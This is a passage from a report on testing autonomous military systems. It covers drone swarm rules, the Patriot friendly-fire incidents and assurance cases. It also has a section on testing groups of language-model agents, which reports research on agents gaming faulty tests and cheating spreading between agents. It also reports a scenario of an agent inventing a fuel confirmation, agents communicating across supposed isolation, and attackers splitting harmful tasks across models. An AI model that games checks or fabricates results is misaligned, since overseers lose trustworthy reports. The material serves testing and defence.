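Command and control is the heading closest to the drone example. Its questions cover preventing a loss of control, handing control to the machine, transferring it between people, recognising emergent behaviour, failing safely and regaining control. Several apply directly to the cap:

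- Are there enough operators for the number of systems?
- Can an operator still control a system when it is part of a swarm?
- Has anyone set thresholds that will alert the commander to emergent behaviour?

The entry's two alarms in five minutes is such a threshold.

Ten questions deal specifically with emergent behaviour, and half of them concern machines that learn or rewrite their own code during an operation. That emphasis could mislead a commander into thinking that the search drones, which learn nothing in flight and follow fixed rules, have no emergent behaviour to manage.

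The questions about failing safely list several options for a system that loses contact with its operator: continue its last task, hold its position, return to base, call for instructions on an emergency channel or destroy itself. For a swarm, whoever writes the rule also has to work out what happens when every drone does the same thing. Holding position is harmless for one drone, but if ten drones do it, they stop searching and don't find the patrol.

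Under mission duration and geographic extent, the study covers missions that last so long or cover so large an area that the conditions planners assumed no longer hold. Its questions include whether a commander can shorten the mission, or divide a large area into smaller ones with uniform conditions and use a system programmed for each. They also include whether the system can compare conditions with the plan just before it acts, and whether a switch can disable its autonomous functions after a set time or outside a set boundary.

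Dividing the area would be a suitable remedy for drones searching the same ground twice in the deep valley, which already has its own time limit. It would not prevent near-collisions if the drones in the valley and those over the open hills shared a radio channel. The switch that turns off the drones' autonomous functions also needs thought, because an operator cannot fly ten drones by hand if they all lose those functions at once.

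Answering all 565 questions at a minute each would take almost nine and a half hours. Stumborg and colleagues expect users to discard questions that don't apply and to prioritise threats to health and safety. They checked the list by asking experts to comment on it, which can reveal gaps but cannot show that using the list prevents accidents.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them automatically and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On the night of 22 March 2003, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. On 2 April, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

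The weaknesses behind these incidents had already appeared in testing and training. Hawley (2007) reviewed the programme's history for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and reported that a series of operational tests had indicated that the software could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach operator training or operating procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this never led to a lasting repair.

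According to Hawley, the programme assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors, but never checked this in testing. The Army also trained the same operators to react quickly and trust the system, which conflicted with that assumption because an operator who trusts every classification cannot correct a wrong one.

The largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the board counted only nine ballistic missile engagements amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engagement. The two shootdowns amounted to one in 20,500 flights. At that rate, testers would have needed about 61,000 representative flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, and this was the figure that alarmed the Army.

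The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several weaknesses combined in the first incident. The software used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types available worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended to land. Its identification equipment had a fault and did not reply. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted backup that might have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the airspace.

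The inquiry also found an operating rule that could not work because the Tornado's crew had no reliable way to tell when it applied. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but some power faults produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew might not know to follow them.

The British inquiry put the time the Patriot crew had to decide at about a minute, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

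Afterwards, the U.S. Army (2004) reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over major actions. The U.S. Army also tried moving the decision to fire from a two-person van to a new centre in the battalion command post, where people would know more about the situation.

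The new equipment and procedure were not enough to solve the problem immediately. Hawley took part in an operational test of the new software and centre, and reports that conditions like those of 2003 and friendly-fire engagements were still far too frequent. The test unit's training had fallen short of its performance goals, so the test does not show how well the changes would have worked with a properly trained crew.

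The Patriot cases were only partly emergent behaviour. The misclassification was not emergent, since testers could reproduce it with one battery and one aircraft that descends without replying. The Tornado's destruction can more reasonably be called emergent, because it arose from an interaction between the software, a silent radio, missing codes, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. The public findings on the F/A-18 give too little detail to judge. Misclassification was not a surprise in either case, and it is most useful to class it as expected undesirable behaviour for which nobody had written an adequate operating rule.

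### Developing the rules alongside the design

The search swarm needs at least 13 drones to meet one of its requirements, but its radio channel can carry only 12. If the programme discovers this after building the swarm, it will have little choice but to cap the number of drones. Earlier in development, the developers could have shortened each position report from 0.10 seconds to 0.06. Twenty drones could then each report every 1.2 seconds, and the concept of operations would not need the cap.

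Tate and Sparrow (2018) argue in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that for autonomous systems the concept of operations is part of the design. They give the example of early autopilots, where engineers found it fairly easy to build one that held an aircraft's direction and height, but much harder to work out procedures that let pilots and autopilots share control without occasional crashes. Because no established theory predicts how a person and an autonomous machine will behave together, developers have to experiment with hardware, software and procedures in parallel.

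This creates an organisational problem. Tate and Sparrow point out that an American programme manager traditionally has no authority over the concept of operations or training. The manager of the search programme could order a shorter radio message but might not be able to change how many drones a unit flies. Costs are also harder to predict, because estimates depend on operating details that only experiments will settle.

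The Department of Defense takes the same view in its February 2025 guidebook, which uses the related term "concept of employment". The Department expects this concept to change with the design, and testing to inform both. It asks testers to set up procedures for describing emergent behaviour whenever it occurs, and to keep the data throughout development so that engineers can refine the design, the concept or both. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the guidebook to testers in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, so its agreement with Tate and Sparrow is not fully independent support.

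Rules can also go out of date. Suppose a software update adds battery data to each position report and lengthens it to 0.12 seconds. Ten drones would still report every 1.2 seconds, but 11 would take 1.32, which is too slow. The cap of ten would look as safe as before, even though the relief drone at every changeover would bring the total to 11 and break the time limit behind the cap. The entry should therefore record the cause of the problem as well as the number, and anyone who changes the radio messages should have to check the entry.

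### Who carries the fault

Critics can object that an operating rule shifts the blame for a design fault from developers to operators. The developers of the search swarm built a radio channel that was too slow, but if a crew launches a 13th drone and two collide, an investigator will find that the crew broke a rule.

Patriot's history supports this objection. Hawley traces the operators' errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and cautions against blaming the crews too much. *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly attributes the shootdowns to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that any risk a programme leaves in the system passes to the commanders who receive it.

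That goes against how responsibility usually moves with autonomous systems. The Department of Defense explains in its autonomy guidebook that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Tate and Sparrow contrast this with a rifle. The armed forces select and train soldiers to avoid shooting the wrong people, and don't expect the rifle's design to prevent it. An autonomous system has to avoid many such outcomes by design, so a programme that makes the operator responsible for preventing one of them should justify doing so.

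Officials did not always blame the crews. Investigators found no negligence by the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement, but that the rules were not robust enough. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 shootdown. The published summary did not explain which procedures they violated or why, so readers cannot tell from it whether the crews could realistically have followed them.

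However, the objection does not rule out every operating rule. Removing a fault can take years, and a patrol that goes missing this winter is better off with ten drones searching for it than with none. Some faults also have no practical repair. A heavier radio would stop the double searching in the valley, for example, but it is not a practical option.

Whether a rule is fair to operators depends on whether they can do what it requires. The cap on drone numbers is fair because the crew can see the count, has minutes to act and controls the launches, and a launch lock can catch a mistake. A rule to "watch for drones on a collision course and steer them apart" would be unfair, because nobody can do that reliably in 1.25 seconds. It would prevent few collisions, and operators could be blamed for the rest.

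Programmes can also make it harder to shift blame onto operators. Developers should record the slow radio channel as an open design fault, with an owner and a repair date, even after the cap takes effect. The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to delay fielding the system, which an operator lacks, and should see the results from busy crews before formally deciding. If a crew later breaks the cap, investigators should compare the conditions with those of the test. Failure under an untested workload would be evidence against the rule as well as the crew.

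## Testing groups of language-model agents in command and control

The search drones follow fixed rules and exchange short messages in a fixed format. A language-model agent works out its own steps and writes to other agents in ordinary language, so testers cannot list its messages in advance. Armed forces are starting to use groups of these agents in command and control, the work of planning, directing and coordinating forces.

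One example is Agent Network, which the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) explains that the programme builds on technology from Palantir and Lumbra and aims to embed agents in existing systems such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. A separate project, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up simulation and testing.

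The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but gives no test plan or pass criteria. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the programme's lead office the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so the promise of testing presumably still stands.

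Other commands have similar plans. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army Cyber Command task force has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents.

### What language-model agents change

Suppose the headquarters running the search for the missing patrol uses four agents. One assesses the drones' sightings, one plans a helicopter pick-up and one arranges fuel. The fourth, a manager, assigns their tasks and merges the results. The commander types, "Bring the patrol home before dark."

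Engineers define the messages between two drones before they build either one, so testers can check every field. The interface between two language-model agents forms only during the run, from what one agent writes and how the next interprets it. A manager agent might turn "before dark" into "by 18:00" in one run and "this evening" in another.

The agents also keep a memory between sessions. If the sightings agent concluded yesterday that the warm objects on the east slope were rocks, that note may affect how it treats a new sighting there today. The agent may therefore behave differently than it did in testing, even though nobody has changed the software. Richard and colleagues describe a related problem at a change of watch, when the new officer inherits the system's inferences mixed with its observations and cannot tell which are which.

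Even with the same memory and the same input, a language model can give different answers. In a group these differences can build up, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose each handover has a 2% chance of distorting the meaning. If the errors are independent and no agent corrects them, the chance of at least one distortion in ten handovers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Richard and colleagues cite work suggesting that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

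A group can also fail even when every agent has done its job. For example, the helicopter agent might plan to refuel at a forward site at 15:00, while the fuel agent sends a truck that arrives at 16:00. Each plan could work if paired with a different one, so the fault appears only when the manager combines them.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind existing test methods. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what the practice examined, when and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They derived eight assumptions from the practices and found that language-model agents weaken all eight.

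| Area | What established tests assume | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar-looking orders to move a unit can have very different consequences |
| Specifying the system | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult during the run |
| Specifying the system | The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | The set can grow after fielding |
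| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Agents reorder priorities as the situation develops |
| Combining parts | Tests of a part predict its behaviour in the whole | Each agent receives text that other agents wrote |
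| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents work quickly and their behaviour shifts |

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. They did not run operational tests, and most of the literature they used predates the fielding of such agents. They had no access to classified programmes, which may already have solved some of the problems. The table is therefore a good guide to what testers should check, but not evidence that any particular system fails.

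They also did not assess how to test supervision, because testing it requires experiments with human operators. This is a significant gap for Agent Network, whose announcement relies on commanders remaining in charge of every decision. A commander who receives options within seconds may have little time to discover that two agents assumed different refuelling times.

For the other areas, Richard and colleagues set out ten claims that a programme would need to support with evidence. Four of these claims are about groups of agents, and they cover composition, interfaces, attribution and propagation, and emergence.

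### Composition: varying the group's structure

The composition claim is that confidence from testing single agents also holds for the group, or that testers can measure any difference and trace it to a design choice. Richard and colleagues propose running the same scenarios with different group structures and comparing the results with what testers would expect from single-agent tests. Testers of the search headquarters could route every message through the manager in some runs and let the helicopter and fuel agents message each other directly in others. Direct messages might reveal the refuelling conflict before the manager merges the plans.

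Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of software framework for connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Testers should vary the models as well as the framework, because four agents built on one model may all make the same mistake, much as identical drones can fail together.

Combinatorial testing can reduce the number of test runs, but it assumes that most failures involve a combination of only a few factors. Nobody has validated that assumption for groups of agents. Random variation is another difficulty. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

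Testers can detect a small effect by repeating runs, but they may need many of them. Suppose experts score each rescue plan out of 100, the scores for any one structure have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a better structure raises the average score by 3 points. With the same error limits as in the comparison of the swarm with fixed strips, testers need about 175 runs with each structure. Comparing five structures would take 875 runs, and experts would have to score the plan from each run.

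*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides evidence that testing models separately can miss what they do in combination. It studies attackers who split a harmful task into parts, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that does not. The tasks included writing hacking scripts and vulnerable code. Richard and colleagues report that in one experiment the combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time on its own.

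This is a good reason for military testers to attack the assembled group as well as each model. A person deliberately chose the models and divided the work between them, as an intruder in the headquarters network might, so the 43% does not measure how often a properly used group would go wrong by accident.

### Interfaces: changing the messages

The second claim is that testers can observe and describe what passes between agents. Richard and colleagues suggest fuzzing, in which software makes many small changes to messages and testers measure how the receiving agents respond. This could show whether each handover increases or reduces a distortion.

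No set of test changes can cover every way to phrase an order in English, because the possible paraphrases are endless, whereas a drone's message has a limited number of fields. Testers also have to decide which changes should affect the plan. Replacing "before dark" with "by nightfall" should leave the rescue plan much the same, but replacing it with "after dark" should alter the plan. Such checks are metamorphic tests, like the comparison of a drone's outward and return flights.

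The comparison must allow for variation between runs with identical wording. If the agents choose a different landing site in 20% of those runs, a different site in 25% of runs with a paraphrase is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

Testers should check separately for omissions, because manager agents in one study of agent groups tended to lose constraints when they divided a task. Testers could add "keep aircraft out of the eastern valley" to the commander's order and check whether the instruction reaches the helicopter agent. A standard delegation form with a field for constraints would make a missing one easier to spot, but the manager could still enter the wrong valley.

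Testers may want to use another language model to judge the thousands of resulting plans. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such a judge's verdicts change when testers reword the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to sorting results for human review than to certifying a system.

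### Attribution: planting errors at handovers

The third claim is that testers can trace a group's failure to its origin and measure how errors spread. Richard and colleagues propose doing this through fault injection at handovers. Testers record a successful run, put a known error into one message, and follow its effects. They might change a fuel delivery time from 15:00 to 16:00 and see whether any agent notices, or whether the manager presents the later time to the commander as fact.

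A list of known failures can help testers choose which errors to plant. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed such a list by closely analysing 150 records of agent groups at work. They then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. Their 14 failure modes fall into three categories: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The modes include repeating steps and losing the history of a conversation.

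The headquarters has six handovers, one to and one from each of the manager's three agents. Planting each of the 14 failures at each handover 20 times would take up to 1,680 runs. That is feasible in simulation, but it would cover only failures already on the list.

The records came from civilian tasks and older models, so the frequency of each failure would probably differ in a modern headquarters. The list is also incomplete for coalitions, in which each country's agents keep their own information and answer to their own commanders. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds further failures that arise only when agents have private information or separate masters, while three of the original failure modes, including lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

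Newer evidence suggests that testers should also plant disagreements. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in fields including medicine, coding and finance. Most failures occurred when agents were trying to reach a decision or recover from an error, and many emerged only after agents first saw one another's answers. Groups sometimes suppressed a correct minority view. Testers could check for this by giving one agent the patrol's true position and two others a plausible wrong position, then seeing which one reaches the commander. The study covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often groups fail, and it did not include military command.

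Failures that nobody planted are harder to trace. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tests software designed to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. In one setting, the software identified the right agent 52% to 69% of the time but the right step only 23% to 38% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would usually start by repairing the wrong step. In the refuelling conflict, there may be no single agent at fault, because the failure comes from the combination of two reasonable plans.

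Agents that check every handover could stop some errors from spreading. Richard and colleagues describe a proposed design in which separate agents check each message and the system can reverse earlier actions. The checkers would catch a missing delivery time, but they could still miss a wrong time written in the correct format.

### Emergence: tracking drift

The fourth claim is that testers can detect and describe new capabilities or goals, wanted or unwanted, that appear in the group. Richard and colleagues point to a framework by Rath that tracks 12 measures of behaviour, covering response consistency, tool use, coordination between agents and respect for limits. Drift, a growing departure from the normal values of these measures, may warn of unwanted behaviour.

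Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds for military use. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. If an alarm sounds only when plan quality falls more than five points below the previous week's level, it will miss a decline of one point a week, even after 20 weeks, when the plans are 20 points worse. Richard and colleagues therefore advise using a fixed baseline alongside any that updates automatically.

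Drift is also only an indirect sign of emergence. It occurs when a group learns to coordinate better, but not when a group has combined plans badly since its first day. Alarms help evaluators decide which records to read and when to retest, but the evaluators still have to work out what the group is doing.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The most detailed experiments on how unwanted behaviour spreads through groups of agents are about cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once for every round it worked in.

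Each agent received a programming problem and several tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for instance, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled code "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Vaid varied what the record contained. The results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

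| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, with a sentence explaining that code passing the tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with an empty record and without that sentence | 6% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

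The second and third rows show that first-round cheating was not emergent under the stricter definition. Vaid describes cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams, because 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. But the sentence about acceptance explains most of the difference between team agents and those working alone, and it had much the same effect on an agent working alone. A single-agent test with the full instructions would therefore have found the cheating.

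The later spread of cheating did depend on interaction. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. A tester who examined the model without showing it any teammates' work would have badly underestimated how often it cheated in a team.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. Agents can also learn how to cheat from the record, which contains code that passes a test that honest code fails. Many agents copied cheats that had been rejected, so rejecting cheats is not enough to stop the copying. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

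The effect of a warning also depended on its timing. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labelled as accepted there.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so a test with only that problem would have suggested that cheating does not spread.

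The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so testers should not assume that a ranking of models from one setting will hold in another. A programme that changes its agents' model will need new evidence about how the group behaves.

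These experiments did not measure how agents would behave in a headquarters. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Military planning seldom has a test that every honest answer fails. But command and control could easily have a shared record and an automatic check, the conditions that let cheating spread.

Suppose software accepts a rescue plan only if it includes a confirmed fuel delivery. One agent cannot get confirmation, so it enters an invented reference number, and the software accepts the plan. Testers could place this plan in the shared record and count how many other agents then invent confirmations. They should repeat the test with the plan marked as rejected and with the plan removed, because comparing the three results would show whether marking the plan as rejected is enough to keep other agents from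 doing the same.

### Checking that separate agents stay separate

Tests like these need a comparison group of agents that have not seen the bad plan. Testers cannot assume that these agents are isolated from the others. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an evaluation. Testers should check the barriers between agents before the main trial and record network traffic throughout it. They can also put a harmless, unique phrase in one agent's files and search for it in the other agents' output.

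If the phrase turns up elsewhere, the testers have found an interaction that the design did not include, and should investigate it as a separate finding. They also have to reassess the strength of their evidence. If agents in 300 clean runs could read one another's messages across runs, the testers may have made only a single observation of one large group.

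## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and when to test again

The testers of the search swarm now have hazard analyses, thousands of simulated searches, ten live flights and a series of crew trials. These provide different kinds of evidence, so whoever decides whether to field the swarm cannot simply add them up. Hazard analysis shows what could go wrong, simulation estimates how often it would happen in modelled conditions, and live flights check whether the model resembles real drones. An assurance case, the structured argument that AERoS builds up stage by stage, connects these results to a conclusion and shows where evidence is missing.

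### An assurance case for the 20 drones

According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, engineers begin an assurance case with a broad claim and split it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They explain why the evidence supports each claim, then look for "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might still be false. The guidebook advises them to do this during development, when they can still change the design if they find a gap.

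Suppose the programme has shortened each position report to 0.06 seconds instead of capping the number of drones, so all twenty can fly together. The broad claim is that they can search 20 square kilometres of hill country for a missing patrol with only the faults the brigade commander has accepted. The results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect: the swarm meets its coverage limits in at least 90% of searches | It met them in 950 of 1,000 simulated searches. In live flights with five drones removed, it covered more ground than drones flying fixed strips | All the live flights used one range, so only the simulator supports the claim for other hills |
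| Unintended behaviour: harmful group behaviour occurs in no more than 1% of searches | Hazard analysis, an event model of three drones, an adversarial search, and 300 new simulated searches without harmful behaviour | A search counts as clean if nobody noticed anything wrong |
| Expected undesirable behaviour: in deep valleys, the drones search no more than 15% of the area twice and finish within 55 minutes | Simulated searches using radio losses recorded from real drones, and trials in which busy crews noticed lost contact | The recordings come from one valley |

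The second claim is the hardest to support. If the alarms and reviewers would recognise only half of all harmful behaviour, 300 clean searches support a limit of 2% rather than 1%. Testers can check the reviewers by mixing recordings of known faults, such as the crowding around the rock, into those they review. But a new kind of fault is probably harder to recognise than a familiar one, so the reviewers' score is likely to overstate how well they would recognise new faults.

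There is also a defeater for the evidence from the live flights. If the flights took place before the developers shortened the position reports, the programme tested a different system. One new flight with twenty drones could confirm how often the reports arrive, but the programme would still need a reason to believe that the old coverage results apply to the changed system.

The guidebook warns that overall confidence in an assurance case is difficult to calculate. Suppose each of the three claims has a 90% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all three are true would be 73%. But they rely on the same simulator. If the only thing that could make any claim false is a simulator fault that would make all three false, the chance is 90%. If no two claims can be false at once, it is 70%. The decision-maker will learn more from the column of weakest links than from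 any of these percentages.

### What the rules require

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its section on testing, which the guidebook reproduces, requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". That phrase sets no threshold for how rare such behaviour must be. A more general requirement to minimise the probability and consequences of failures covers behaviour the programme already knows about.

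Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The director of operational test and evaluation judges whether the testing of weapons under that office's oversight was rigorous enough, but is not one of the approvers.

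Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. A system used as Patriot was in 2003 would probably be exempt. It would still need testing, but the senior officials would not have to examine the kind of interaction that destroyed the Tornado.

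The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the search drones either, but the guidebook recommends following the directive's principles for all autonomous systems. Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), does cover unarmed autonomous systems. It requires test teams to document unexpected or emergent behaviour and to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

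The manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions among simple components. Under that definition, neither the drones' planned division of the hills nor the double searching in the valley is emergent. A programme that followed this wording could therefore document the surprises and overlook the other two claims in its assurance case. Another clause requires testers to characterise emergent behaviour while a system "learns and changes its behavior". Like the CNA questions, this clause emphasises learning in a way that could mislead.

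The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Language-model agents that only advise commanders therefore seem to fall outside both documents, though the department's general test rules still apply.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. The January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research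 Service (2026) listed as the latest in March, therefore appears to remain in force. Congress may also add requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on one such proposal.

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike the American directive, it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. It relies on Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee compliance in their own parts of the ministry.

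### Who checks the developers' evidence

An assurance case can be trusted only as far as someone has tried to refute it, and developers have little incentive to refute their own. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires test data that developers never receive. For the search swarm, this could be maps, rock positions and radio failures that only the independent testers hold. The testers would have to replace any scenario they showed the developers, because the next version of the swarm might pass it without being better in general.

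The Pentagon's operational test office now has fewer people to do this checking. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and its contractor support ended, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The cut did not change the office's authority, which is set by law. But if the office oversees as many programmes as before, each staff member has about twice as many to examine.

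The services have their own test agencies, so the office's smaller size doesn't necessarily mean that any particular test has become worse. Testing of interactions between systems from different programmes is more likely to have suffered. A service agency testing the search drones has little reason to check how they behave near another service's drones, and Porter and colleagues wanted somebody central to be responsible for that.

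### What should reopen the decision

The Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough from those of the approved version. The list does not mention the number of vehicles or which other systems operate beside them, but it should for swarms.

In the search swarm, such a change could be as small as adding one drone. Even with the shorter reports, twenty drones only just meet the 1.25-second limit for avoiding a collision, and a 21st would raise the interval between one drone's reports to 1.26 seconds.

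New software can have the same effect. The guidebook recommends code isolation, which separates safety-critical code from other code so that changes to the other code need less testing. That makes sense within one drone, but all the drones share a radio channel. If a camera update classed as noncritical made each drone's turn on the channel 5% longer, the interval for twenty drones would again be 1.26 seconds. Before reducing the testing for an update, testers should check whether it changes anything the drones share.

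A unit may also update a few drones at a time, so that old and new software versions fly together during the changeover. Testing twenty drones that all run the old version, and then twenty that all run the new one, does not cover that mixture. The programme can either test mixed groups or forbid them.

An update may add a new mode, such as letting a drone stop searching and hover above a valley to relay messages. Under the directive, the test office can order extra tests of each new operating state, and may require a new test of the whole system if the possible transitions between states have changed. The second provision matters more for a swarm because, even if each drone hovers perfectly, several might leave the search at once after detecting the same gap in communications.

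**A new mission** can invalidate the evidence even if the machine hasn't changed. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy static targets such as buildings. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed techniques for using the same bomb. The department expects units to adapt autonomous systems in similar ways. But much of the GBU-12's adaptability came from the people using it. An autonomous system has no operator in continuous control, so testers will have to show whether the new use works.

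Suppose a unit uses the search swarm to look for a patrol that is still walking. At four kilometres an hour, the patrol could travel three kilometres during a 45-minute search and enter ground the drones have already marked as searched. Repeated sightings could also look like several different groups. The drones would be following the same rules in the same hills, but 95% coverage would no longer mean a 95% chance of passing over the patrol.

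The guidebook also warns against the opposite mistake of burdening a useful adaptation with outdated tests. Testers of the walking-patrol mission could reuse the evidence on battery life and radio timing, but would need new evidence on repeated sightings and on how long searched ground should stay marked.

An enemy who knows how the drones work could deliberately change the conditions, for example by putting 300 cheap heaters in the search area. That many warm objects would seem implausible in a peacetime test. If a drone spent one minute flying and looking for each heater, the heaters would use up 300 of the swarm's 900 drone-minutes. The remaining 600 would be just enough to search the area if the drones divided the ground perfectly, but they do not.

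### Watching the swarm in service

The guidebook recommends post-acceptance testing, which continues after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. This testing combines continuous monitoring with realistic exercises and red teams, which deliberately try to make the system fail. It requires staff, disrupts operations and risks exposing sensitive data.

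The manual requires programmes to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational testing. For the search swarm, one criterion could be based on the claim that harmful behaviour occurs in no more than 1% of searches. If that is true, two or more cases in a unit's first 20 searches would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so two cases should reopen the decision. With many units reporting, some would reach two by chance, so the programme should also check their combined record.

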